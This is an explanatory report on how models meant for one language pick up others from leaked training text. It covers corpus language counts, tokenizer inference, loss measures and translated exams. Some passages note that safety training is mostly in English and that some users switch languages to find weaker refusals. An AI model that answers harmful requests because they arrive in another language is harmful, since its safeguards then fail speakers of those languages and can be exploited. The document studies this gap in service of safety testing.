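# Models trained on many languages but meant for one: effects on the intended language and on safety testing

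## Why a model meant for one language learns others

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a huge collection of documents, most of them from the web. Developers release many models for a single language, usually English, but the documents nearly always include text in other languages. The model can therefore read and write languages that its developer did not intend to support and may never have tested.

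Text in other languages takes up training that could have gone to the intended language, though it may also improve the model's performance in that language. It also raises a safety concern. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they do most of that training and testing in English, as Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues describe in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025). A model that refuses a request in English may not refuse the same request in Swahili, and testing in English can't show whether it does.

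The intended language is not always English. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes ELMOD, a German-first model for mobile phones whose extra language is English.

### How developers build and test a model

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) divides the development of a language model into two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text, the pre-training corpus. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's largest Llama 3 model was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

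A tokenizer whose vocabulary is drawn mostly from English keeps many English words whole but splits words from other languages into fragments. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reported that the English model RoBERTa needed an average of 2.59 tokens per Basque word, while a model with a multilingual vocabulary needed 1.78.

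After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers teach it to follow them in post-training, using example conversations and human judgements of its answers. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Post-training uses far fewer examples than there are documents in the corpus, and Peppin and colleagues note that the datasets for teaching models to follow instructions are almost entirely in English. The model therefore learns to refuse mostly from English examples, even though its abilities come from text in many languages.

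Tests of refusal often measure attack success rate and over-refusal. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers with harmful content. If 12 of 200 such prompts succeed, the rate is 6%. The rate can also be low because the model cannot understand the prompts. Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0% but would be useless.

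Languages with a lot of digital text are called high-resource and those with little are called low-resource, though studies draw the line in different places. Data is easily available for only about 1,500 of the roughly 7,000 languages spoken today. The number of people who speak a language is a poor predictor of how much text it has.

### Four sets of languages

"Which languages does this model have?" can mean at least four things.

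| Set | A language belongs to it if | How to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Languages in the corpus | the model met text in it during pre-training | count the corpus with language identification, software that classifies text by language |
| Languages the model can use | the model understands requests and writes useful answers in it | test the model's abilities in that language |
| Languages tested for safety | someone has measured harmful answers and refusals in it | look at the test records |
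| Supported languages | the developer says people may use the model in it | read the model card, the document that describes a model and its purpose |

A developer can change which languages it supports without changing the model, but how well the model handles each language depends on the model itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, show how far this ability can extend beyond English. OpenAI trained them on a "mostly English" dataset, according to *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the larger model's scores, at its highest reasoning effort, on a multiple-choice exam that professionals had translated into 14 languages. It got 90.0% right on the English original, 85.9% in Spanish, 72.3% in Swahili and 62.4% in Yoruba.

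The threshold for counting Yoruba as a language the model can use depends on the purpose. A result of 62% is probably too low for a tutoring service. The threshold for safety testing is lower, because an answer with clumsy grammar and a few mistakes can still do harm.

Asking a model which languages it knows is not a very reliable way to find out. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 20 different wordings. It then had each model write a sentence in every language it had claimed and checked the sentences with a language classifier. Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from one language to 183, depending on the wording. After the check, English was the only language left in the results for all 20 wordings. The paper therefore distinguishes between the languages a model claims, those it can produce, those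 in which it does real tasks reliably, and those on the developer's official list.

Official lists of supported languages may include a language only because it appears in the training corpus. Peppin and colleagues point out that this is a poor basis for calling a language supported, since most models have seen many languages by default. They would rather know how much effort developers devoted to each language, and how the model scored in it on performance and safety.

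The four sets rarely match. Meta, for example, trained Llama 4 on 200 languages but supports 12. A mismatch may be harmless, since the corpus can contain too little of a language for the model to learn to use it. The problem is languages that the model can use but in which nobody has tested its safety.

### Three routes to a mismatch

**Leakage through filters.** A developer who wants an English corpus usually starts with a crawl of the whole web and runs a language classifier over it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers kept documents that scored above 0.65 for English. Some text in other languages still gets through such a filter, and raising the threshold to remove more of it would also discard good English, such as dialect and short dialogue.

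Some text has no single correct language label. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read samples of the lines that a classifier had marked as non-English in supposedly English corpora. Most were entirely in another language, but others mixed two languages, gave a sentence beside its translation, or were English with a foreign name in the middle. A filter that judges whole documents will pass an English page that quotes a paragraph of German. Non-English text made up under 1% of each corpus, but in a large corpus that still comes to hundreds of millions of tokens. Blevins and Zettlemoyer concluded that no model pre-trained at scale is truly monolingual.

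Leakage can also teach a model to translate. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) found more than 30 million translation pairs across at least 44 languages in the training text of PaLM, an earlier Google model. None had been included on purpose. In small-scale experiments, removing this bilingual text substantially reduced the models' ability to translate, though the effect was smaller in larger models.

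Filtering out other languages is harder when the intended language is rare on the web. ELMOD's language filter kept 19 million (0.83%) of the 2.3 billion documents in one snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If a filter like this wrongly accepted one in a thousand of the documents in other languages, it would let in about 2.3 million of them, roughly an eighth of everything it kept. The same error rate would contaminate an English corpus far less, because much more of the web is in English. In an audit, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that about 2% of lines in a Swahili corpus were in other languages, compared with none in the English sample, although noisier sources may explain part of the difference.

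Some developers deliberately add other languages, sometimes to prepare for a later release. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Over 5% of these were in more than 30 languages other than English, included "to prepare for upcoming multilingual use cases" (Meta, 2024). Meta warned that it did not expect the model to perform as well in these languages as in English. The model card listed English as the intended language and put use in any other out of scope. Three months later, Meta released Llama 3.1 with support for eight languages.

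Another motive is cross-lingual transfer, where a model applies what it learned in one language to another. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that adding one other language to English-only post-training improved results in English in 75% of configurations, with median gains of 3.4% in mathematical reasoning and 0.88% in a task that involves calling software functions. These experiments do not show that the same holds for pre-training, but they give a developer of an English product a reason to include other languages in the training data.

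**Building on a multilingual base.** Many companies that sell an English product never pre-train a model. Pre-training is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million for 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors, not counting earlier research. A company can instead download an open model, train it a little further on its own English examples and sell the result. The product starts with whatever languages the base model had.

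In the model card for *Llama 3.1 8B*, Meta discloses that it trained the model on more languages than the eight it supports. It makes developers who adapt the model for other languages responsible for its safe use in those languages, and strongly discourages conversation in unsupported languages without extra training and controls. This warning clearly applies to a company planning a product in Polish, but a company planning one in English has less reason to think it applies, even though its product may also answer in Polish.

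### Why a stated limit leaves the ability in place

A statement of intended use sets other developers' expectations and clarifies who is responsible for what, but it does not change the model's weights. Meta acknowledges that Llama 3.1 may still produce text in languages that fall short of the company's thresholds for safety and helpfulness.

Models also tend not to enforce such limits themselves. Mukherjee and colleagues gave their five models stories, conversations, translations and programming tasks in 203 languages and explicitly allowed them to decline anything they could not do reliably. The models still typically attempted more than 94% of the tasks, but got far fewer right. A user who uses an unsupported language will therefore usually get an answer, often a bad one, with no sign that the quality has dropped.

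Bilingual users will sometimes switch to a language the model wasn't meant for without thinking about it. Someone who chats with an English assistant may paste in a letter from a relative and continue in Spanish. People also choose models for reasons other than the languages a model supports. Peppin and colleagues cite the French developer Mistral, which claimed support for only a handful of languages. Its models still had many multilingual users, more than some models built for dozens of languages. Slator, a language-industry publication, reported in *Why OpenAI's Open-Weight GPT-OSS Is Getting the Language Industry's Attention* that early users tried the mostly English gpt-oss for translation. Some praised the results, while others complained of questionable Japanese and mistakes in German grammar and spelling.

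People in bilingual families and workplaces often mix languages within a single message. Mixed text was among the most common kinds of non-English material that Blevins and Zettlemoyer found, so a model's training data may well include it. An "English only" rule is hard to apply to a message that is half English.

Other people try different languages in search of weaker safeguards. They don't need to speak the language, since translation software is free. Peppin and colleagues distinguish this deliberate misuse from harmful output that users in poorly served language communities encounter unknowingly. The distinction matters because developers who consider only their customers may see a harmful answer in a language few of them speak as a negligible risk.

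### A hypothetical English assistant

To put numbers on these gaps, suppose a developer pre-trains an assistant on 10 trillion tokens, 95% of them English and 5% spread across 30 other languages. The developer supports only English and has so far run safety tests only in English. As released in April 2024, Llama 3 was a real model much like this one, with a somewhat larger corpus.

The five percent comes to 500 billion tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion in 2020, a figure that *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) cites. Divided evenly, the 500 billion would give each of the 30 languages about 17 billion tokens.

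English and a few other high-resource languages dominate real training data. To counter this imbalance, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) repeated text in the smaller languages when training a model for 34 European languages, and alternated between natural proportions and equal shares during training. As a rough illustration, suppose the second-largest of the 30 languages has half as much text as the largest, the third has a third as much, and so on. The largest would then have about 125 billion tokens and the smallest about 4 billion. Real corpora can be even more uneven.

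Even equal token counts would not mean equal amounts of text. At the rates that Blevins and Zettlemoyer measured for Basque, 17 billion tokens hold about 9.6 billion words with the multilingual vocabulary and 6.6 billion with the English one. Foreign text that leaks into the "English" part adds to the total. If one token in a thousand of that part were in another language, the corpus would hold another 9.5 billion foreign tokens, possibly in languages that the developer never listed.

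This assistant's training corpus contains at least 31 languages, but the developer supports only one and the safety tests cover only one. No one will know how many languages the assistant can use until someone measures it.

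## Finding out which languages a model has learned

A developer who has the training corpus can count the languages in it, but still has to test which of them the model can use. Anyone without the corpus has to infer its languages from the tokenizer and the model's behavior.

### Counting the languages in a corpus

The count has four steps:

1. Run a language classifier over the text, one line or one document at a time.
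2. Accept a label only if the classifier's confidence is above a threshold.
3. Add up the tokens with each label.
4. Have people read a sample of the labelled text, and correct the totals for the errors they find.

A classifier that labels each line can find foreign-language paragraphs that a single label for the whole document would miss, but it makes more mistakes because many lines are only a few words long. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) reports that a 2018 pipeline for building web corpora applied fastText, a small and fast classifier, to each line, while the OSCAR project later moved to classifying whole documents.

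The right threshold depends on the purpose. FineWeb, an English web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, keeps documents that fastText scores at 0.65 or more for English, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Dolma, another open corpus, uses 0.5. *Dolma* (2024) reports that this setting kept every document in a collection of spoken and written English from nine countries, and most would have passed even at 0.9. But *AboutMe* (2024) found that English filters gave low scores to web pages from Asia, partly because many of those pages do contain a second language.

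To count foreign text, a researcher can set a threshold on the score for the foreign language, so that a line counts as Spanish only if its Spanish score is high enough. A more conservative method is to run two classifiers and count only the text on which they agree. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) used this method to estimate how much stray Dutch and Polish was in the training data of XGLM, a multilingual model.

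An English tokenizer inflates the token counts of other languages, so it helps to report words or documents as well.

The hand check needs a sample of text the classifier marked as foreign, to see how often it mislabels English, and a sample of text it marked as English, to see what foreign text it missed. The second sample has to be larger because foreign lines are rare in it. If 200 lines contain no foreign text, the true share could still be as high as 1.5%. It takes about 3,000 lines with no foreign text to be 95% confident that the share is below 0.1%.

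### Where classifiers go wrong

Even people find it hard to identify the language of short lines. For *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), volunteers, mostly language researchers, labelled web text in languages they knew. The resulting test has 373,230 lines in 109 languages. Volunteers working on different languages marked the phrase "Post a Comment" as Indonesian, Vietnamese, Swahili or English. The team dropped all lines of fewer than ten characters because it made little sense to ask what language they were in.

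Dialects and closely related languages are also hard to tell apart, and sometimes no single label is correct. Of 2,043 lines that had received two different labels, 1,218 were labelled as two kinds of Arabic. The team also used a quick English detector to clean the data, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Shona and Southern Sotho because it misclassified too much text in those languages as English.

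Finding mixed-language text requires identifying the languages within each document. Briakou and colleagues labelled the language of each token and searched for documents with unbroken runs in two languages. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) scored each sentence for two languages and averaged the scores, weighted by sentence length, to get each language's share P of the document. They then computed the entropy, H = −Σ P log P, which is zero for a document in one language and highest for an even split. They flagged documents with entropy above 0.1, which made up 5% of the corpus. With natural logarithms, a document reaches that threshold when about 2% of it is in the second language. A language model then checked the flagged documents and classified about 2% of the corpus as bilingual, so more than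 half of the flags were false alarms.

Some text isn't in any language. *KréyoLID* lists badly converted PDFs, letters with spaces between them and scripts mixed for decoration as examples. A classifier has no suitable label for such text and may assign it to an obscure language.

The largest errors are in rare languages, for the same reason that a German filter lets in a larger share of foreign text than an English one. Suppose that 1,000 lines in a crawl of 100 million are in a certain language. A classifier finds 950 of them and wrongly gives the same label to one in 10,000 of the other lines. Even this low error rate adds about 10,000 false lines, so more than 90% of the lines with that label are not in the language. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports contamination of this size in real data, usually from a widely used relative of the rare language. It used lists of words that are common in one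 language and unusual in others, and found that in roughly a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of documents contained none of the listed words. A small total for a rare language is therefore weak evidence that the model was trained on that language at all.

Accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to accuracy on web text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested eight classifiers and scored them by F1, which combines the share of a language's lines that a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are correct. GlotLID, the strongest overall, scored 96.5 out of 100 on professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the new web lines, counting only languages it covers. Most of the others scored in the 50s to 70s on the web lines. Even these web scores may be too high, because the team had used existing classifiers, including GlotLID, to find text for the volunteers to label.

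GPT-5, a large language model released in 2025, scored lower than GlotLID. The gap was small on 76 widely covered languages, with 91.8 for GPT-5 and 93.5 for GlotLID. On a set of African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6, at a far higher cost per line.

### How much text a filter lets through

Suppose that 45% of the tokens in a crawl are English, and that a filter keeps 98% of the English and 1% of everything else. Of every 10,000 tokens, the filter keeps 4,410 of the 4,500 in English and 55 of the 5,500 in other languages. About 1.2% of the filtered text is then not English. In a filtered corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that is about 120 billion tokens.

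More generally, if p is the English share of the crawl, k the share of English that the filter keeps and f the share of other text that it lets through, then

foreign share = (1 − p)f / (pk + (1 − p)f).

The result hardly depends on k. A filter that kept only 90% of the English would leave 1.3% foreign text instead of 1.2%. But the result is almost proportional to f, the figure developers are least likely to know. In the tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, the average false positive rate on the 76 shared languages ran from 0.1% for the best classifier to 1.4% for the worst. Putting those rates into the formula gives between 12 billion and 170 billion foreign tokens. This range is only a rough guide, because the rates are averages over many languages, not the rate at which each classifier mistakes foreign text for English.

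The English text of the hypothetical assistant in the previous section contained one foreign token in a thousand. Achieving that rate with the same crawl would require a filter with an f of about 0.08%, which is optimistic.

The amount of English in non-English corpora varies just as much. *Continual Learning Under Language Shift* (2023) classified around 3% of the examples in a Norwegian corpus as English, 1% in a Danish one and under 0.5% in an Icelandic one. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* found at most 0.1% English in the non-English corpora used for its main analysis.

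### An early count, from 2022

Blevins and Zettlemoyer counted the non-English lines in the corpora behind BERT, RoBERTa and T5, three English models in wide use at the time. They ran fastText on every line and counted a line as non-English if it scored above 0.6 for another language. They then read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus.

| Corpus | Size | Estimated non-English tokens | Flagged lines that were English (of 200) | Flagged lines in no language (of 200) |
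| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BookCorpus | 4.2 GB | 322,000 | 26 | 2 |
| English Wikipedia | 11.8 GB | 983,000 | 22 | 3 |
| Stories | 31 GB | 682,000 | 55 | 22 |
| OpenWebText | 38 GB | 18.6 million | 12 | 6 |
| CC-News | 76 GB | 201 million | 6 | 0 |
| C4 | 305 GB | 406 million | 3 | 1 |

The figure for C4 is a projection from the first 14% of the corpus. In the hand check, 77 of the 200 flagged lines from Stories were errors, many of them snippets of dialogue. If the errors were spread evenly over the tokens, Stories would hold about 420,000 non-English tokens, not 682,000. The same correction would lower the C4 figure by only 2%.

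Non-English text made up 0.78% of RoBERTa's training data and 0.22% of T5's. Few people would have guessed that the most common non-English language in RoBERTa's data was Albanian. It had 42.5 million tokens, almost all from the news crawl, compared with 40.3 million for Spanish and only 45,000 for Chinese.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested how well the models predicted missing words in Wikipedia text in other languages and labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on. RoBERTa did better in languages with more text in its corpus. The rank correlation between the amount of text and prediction loss was −0.67 for the smaller RoBERTa and −0.69 for the larger. The correlation between the amount of text and labelling performance was 0.59 and 0.67, respectively. A language's similarity to English mattered less. For T5, the amount of text had almost no correlation with labelling performance (0.13),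 probably because T5's tokenizer replaced many characters outside the Latin alphabet with a placeholder. The correlation rose to 0.31 when languages in non-Latin scripts were excluded.

These are correlations, and languages with a lot of leaked text may also differ in other ways from languages with little. Labelling words also takes less skill than answering a question. Blevins and Zettlemoyer suggested retraining the models on text verified as English only, but doubted that anyone could produce such text in large amounts.

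### Retraining without the foreign text

In a 2023 study, Briakou and colleagues found that about 1.4% of PaLM's training examples contained two languages, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation. The amount of bilingual text in a language correlated closely with the amount of monolingual text (r = 0.94), so counting the monolingual text in a language gives a fair idea of how much bilingual text comes with it.

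They then trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and removed more of the foreign text at each step. They replaced the removed text, so every model of a given size trained on the same amount. The table shows how well the models translated French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without worked examples in the prompt. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

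| Training text | 1B model | 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only, as far as the classifier could tell | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The last row matters most for a model meant for English. The smaller model could no longer translate, but the larger one kept about 70% of its score. Briakou and colleagues suggest that it used foreign text the classifier had missed and similarities between languages, since it could translate only from languages in the Latin alphabet. Filtering for English left a model that could still read some French but wrote it far worse. When the prompt included five examples, the 8B model's score for translation out of English fell from 47.7 to 25.8, on a different scale based on shared characters. Current models are much larger than these, and if the trend with size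 continues, they will need even less foreign text to learn a related language.

Shao and colleagues retrained 12 models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each on 60 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of French, German or Spanish. Removing the 2% of documents that mixed the two languages cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that contained translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2. Restoring the far more numerous documents that mixed languages without translating raised it only to 12.4.

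Much of the damage came from the model answering in the wrong language. When asked to translate into German, the model trained without mixed documents produced German only 44% of the time and otherwise mostly repeated the English, while the model trained on all the data produced German 87% of the time. Scores on reasoning and comprehension barely changed. Removing bilingual pages would therefore make a model worse at translating without making it monolingual.

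These models still had plenty of text in their second language, unlike models that learn a language through leakage. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used proportions closer to those of a leaky English corpus, with 60 billion tokens of English and 600 million of Chinese. When the researchers replaced the documents that mixed languages, a score for how similarly the model represents a sentence and its translation fell from 0.66 to 0.43. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead added artificially mixed text to small corpora of English, Dutch and Chinese, and the models' representations of a sentence and its translation moved closer together, especially across scripts.

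Some of this similarity arises even when languages aren't mixed in training. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compared models that had each learned a single language and found that a simple rotation could map one model's internal representations onto another's. This may be why comprehension held up in the experiments by Shao and colleagues. It would also mean that an English model needs relatively little text in a second language to connect that language with what it has already learned, although none of these studies tested that directly.

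### When the corpus is closed: evidence from the tokenizer

Most leading developers keep their training data secret, but they publish their tokenizers because customers pay by the token. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Mixture Inference* how to use a tokenizer to infer the mix of languages in the text it was built from. The common way to build a tokenizer is to start from single bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The finished tokenizer lists these merges in order, and the order depends on the mix of languages in the text.

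At each step, the merged pair must have been at least as frequent as every other pair. If a is a language's unknown share of the text and c is how often a pair occurs in a sample of that language, then the sum of a × c over all languages must be at least as large for the merged pair as for any other. The thousands of merges each give such a condition, and a standard optimisation method finds the shares that fit them best. In tests on tokenizers built from known mixtures, the estimated shares were typically off by one or two hundredths of a percentage point.

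By this method, GPT-2's tokenizer was built on text that was 99% English. GPT-4o's was built on text that was 39% non-English, with 68 languages each making up at least 0.1%. A tokenizer shows which languages a developer was preparing for, but its training text may differ greatly from the model's. The tokens that Meta added for Llama 3 came from text that was 48% non-English, while just over 5% of the model's training corpus was non-English.

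A simpler measure is the number of tokens per word. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) calculated this by running Wikipedia articles written in each language through each model's tokenizer. Claude Opus 4.8 has no public tokenizer, so the researchers used Anthropic's token-counting service and subtracted the fixed overhead for each message. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) counted tokens per character for Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese, which don't put spaces between words.

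A high number of tokens per word suggests that the tokenizer's developer had little text in the language, but it can have other causes, such as the rules for splitting text before any merging. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compared two tokenizers that differed in one such rule. One needed 4.78 tokens per Nepali word and the other 1.58. Under the worse rule, raising the share of Nepali in the tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95% changed the result by only 1.7%. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) points out that the average also doesn't show whether common words are kept as single tokens.

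A model can use fewer tokens per word in a language than another model that saw more of that language in training. Blevins and Zettlemoyer measured 1.73 tokens per Romanian word for T5 and 2.02 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's training data contained about 30 million tokens of Romanian, far more than they found in T5's, but T5's developers had included Romanian when they built its tokenizer.

Tokens per word is somewhat related to a model's ability in a language. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared tokens per word with exam accuracy for ten models in five subjects. More tokens went with lower accuracy in all 50 comparisons, but only 24 were statistically significant. Languages with many tokens per word also tend to have little training text, so the comparison cannot show which of the two lowers accuracy. Tokens per word is most useful for deciding which languages to test first.

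### Measuring how well the model predicts text

A model that has learned a language should predict text in that language well. Testing this requires the probability that the model gives to each token of a text. These probabilities can be computed for models with downloadable weights, but many commercial services do not provide them. A token with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits to the total, and one with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit. The total divided by the number of characters in the text is the loss in bits per character, and a lower loss means better prediction.

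This works well for comparing models in one language. The smaller RoBERTa, for example, had clearly learned some German. It needed 1.82 bits per character on German, compared with 3.43 for BERT and 1.36 for XLM-R, a model deliberately trained on many languages.

Comparing languages is harder. Suppose a model spends 90 bits on an English sentence and 90 on its Chinese translation. If the English has 120 characters and the Chinese 40, the losses are 0.75 and 2.25 bits per character, even though the model predicted both equally well. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) found this bias in real models. Of the four languages it compared on BLOOM, a multilingual model, Chinese was second only to English in the amount of training data, yet it came last in bits per character. Averaging over tokens was also misleading. Russian came first, although BLOOM had seen little of it, because the tokenizer broke Russian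 into many small pieces that were each easy to predict.

The paper recommends adding up the loss over sentences that are translations of one another, without dividing by anything. This method ranked BLOOM's languages as its training data would suggest. Rankings were unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled at around 500. The method needs good translations, which many languages lack, and it assumes that a sentence carries about the same amount of information in every language.

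Tokenizers can also distort comparisons within a language. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) compared a model trained only on Tamil with one trained on four languages. The multilingual model looked better in perplexity, which averages over tokens (44.0 against 50.8), but worse in bits per byte (0.385 against 0.359). Lower is better on both measures. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) shows that dividing by bytes removes much of the tokenizer's influence but not all of it, so small differences in bits per byte between models mean little.

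Placeholders can make bits per character useless for measuring how well a model predicts a language. BERT appeared to predict Korean better than English, at 0.78 bits per character against 1.29, because its tokenizer had turned 60% of the Korean tokens into the same placeholder, which is easy to predict.

Even a valid loss measures only how well a model predicts text. A model can continue a Finnish newspaper article well and still fail to follow an instruction in Finnish.

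### Testing knowledge in translation

An exam translated into many languages is closer to what users do, and it can be given to any model that answers questions. OpenAI used a test of this kind to score gpt-oss in 14 languages. The useful figure is the gap between a model's score in a given language and its score in English on the same questions. If each question has four options, guessing would score about 25%, so a score near that is no evidence of ability.

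Comparing a model's scores across languages requires questions that match in subject and difficulty. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) used different sets of questions for English and Indian languages, and models averaged 62% on the English set and 48% on the other. The paper does not attribute the difference to language, because the two sets may also differ in subject and difficulty. Locally written exams are better tests of what speakers of a language care about, but 60% on a Korean exam isn't equivalent to 60% on an Arabic one. Machine translating a single set of questions keeps the content the same but adds errors, so a low score may reflect a badly translated question.

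Scores can also be too high if the English exam was in the training data, because the model may have memorised the answers. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on a well-known exam in one language at a time and found that its scores also rose in other languages. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) warns that translated questions are hard to detect in a corpus, since a search for matching text will miss them. Using new questions translated by people avoids most of this contamination.

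Multiple-choice exams also don't show whether a model can write in a language. They test reading, and the model only has to answer each question with a single letter.

### Checking the language of the answer

The simplest way to test whether a model can write in a language is to ask it questions in that language and see whether it answers in the same one. Researchers call a failure to do so language confusion. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) used a benchmark in 15 languages with two versions, one with prompts entirely in the target language and one with English prompts that ask for an answer in that language. An answer passes if a classifier identifies every line as being in the right language. All the weaknesses of classifiers apply here too, so *UrduBench* (2026) left out very short answers.

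Passing shows only that the model can keep to a language. In UrduBench, the small model Gemma 3 4B answered mathematics questions in Urdu 98.8% of the time but got only 64% of them right. Strong models also occasionally use the wrong script. In answers that should have contained no Latin letters, *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found them in 0.7% of those from GPT-5's chat version and 5.1% of those from the open model Qwen3-235B. These errors don't mean that either model failed to learn the languages.

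A failed test is just as easy to misread, because the result depends on the wording of the prompt. When Briakou and colleagues asked PaLM to translate from English and named the languages in English, it wrote in the right language 69% of the time. This rose to 97% when they used each language's own name for itself, such as "Français" for French, so the model already knew the languages it had failed to write in. Testers should therefore try several wordings, including an explicit request for the language, before recording a failure.

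A model that answers a Yoruba question well in English fails the test because its answer is in the wrong language, but it has understood the question. For someone deciding which languages to test for safety, Yoruba therefore counts as a language the model has learned to read.

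## Choosing how much text in other languages to train on

Text in other languages can replace some of the text in the intended language, if the token budget is fixed, or add to it, if the developer trains for longer. Much of the dispute over whether other languages harm performance in the intended one comes from confusing these two cases.

The hypothetical English assistant is trained on 9.5 trillion English tokens and 500 billion tokens in 30 other languages. Those 500 billion replaced English text if the developer would otherwise have trained on 10 trillion English tokens, and added to it if the developer would otherwise have trained on only the 9.5 trillion.

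| | English-only alternative | The assistant | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing | 10 trillion English | 9.5 trillion English, 0.5 trillion other | 5% less English, same amount of training |
| Adding | 9.5 trillion English | 9.5 trillion English, 0.5 trillion other | same English, 5.3% more training |

Training on text in other languages may directly help or harm a model's English. This direct effect is the only change in the model if the developer adds that text without removing any English. The model also loses what it would have learned from the removed English text if the other languages replace some of it.

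### What the missing English is worth

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training text. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted several such laws. For models trained only on English, they got

loss = 0.67 + e^6.18 / N^0.41 + e^8.25 / D^0.41,

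where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 0.67 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other two terms shrink as the model and the corpus grow.

For a model of 8 billion parameters, cutting D from 10 trillion to 9.5 trillion raises the last term from about 0.0179 to 0.0183, in a total loss of about 0.73. Halving the English text would raise it to 0.024. These figures are rough because the experiments behind the formula used far less text, but removing 5% of the English looks negligible. It matters even less if the developer has run out of new English text, because the missing tokens would have been repeats, and a model learns less from each repetition.

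Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, directly tested the effect of replacing English text with text in other languages. They trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in 30 languages, varying the English share from 0% to 100% in steps of about ten percentage points. English loss fell and English benchmark scores rose as the share grew, so replacing English text does make models worse at English. The steps are too large to show how much worse a model gets when only 5% is replaced.

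Loss on the other languages stayed roughly level until English made up about 40% of the text, and benchmark scores in those languages did not fall even beyond that. In another set of runs, Foroutan and colleagues kept about 90 billion tokens in the other languages and added English on top, up to 60% of the total. This hardly affected performance in the other languages. These runs don't measure how adding other languages affects English, which is what a developer of an English model needs to know.

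### The curse of multilinguality

Even if English keeps all its text, adding other languages could lower performance in English, because everything the model learns has to fit into a fixed number of parameters. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues named this problem the curse of multilinguality in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), the paper that introduced XLM-R. They wrote that adding languages at first helps low-resource languages, because the model can apply what it learns from similar languages with more text, but that past a certain point each new language lowers performance in all of them.

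Their results suggested that adding languages harms larger models less. With extra capacity, a model for 30 languages matched one for 7. A model for 100 languages still lagged, which they attributed to its vocabulary. Every model had a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, or about 21,000 per language for 7 languages but only 1,500 for 100. Chang, Arnett and colleagues later studied 250 languages in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), but their models had at most 45 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

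The curse of multilinguality may be avoidable in principle. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a model's embedding space, the space of internal vectors in which it represents text, needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 10 languages to 100 therefore takes no more extra capacity than going from 1 to 10. The models tested in the paper still got worse with more languages, by an amount that depended on the data, computing power and evaluation method.

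Two experiments found harm from adding text in other languages without removing any existing text. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a paper about a small model with a focus on Russian, compares two models of 750 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. One was trained only on English, and the other on the same amount of English plus text in three other languages. The multilingual model predicted English text less well and did worse on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

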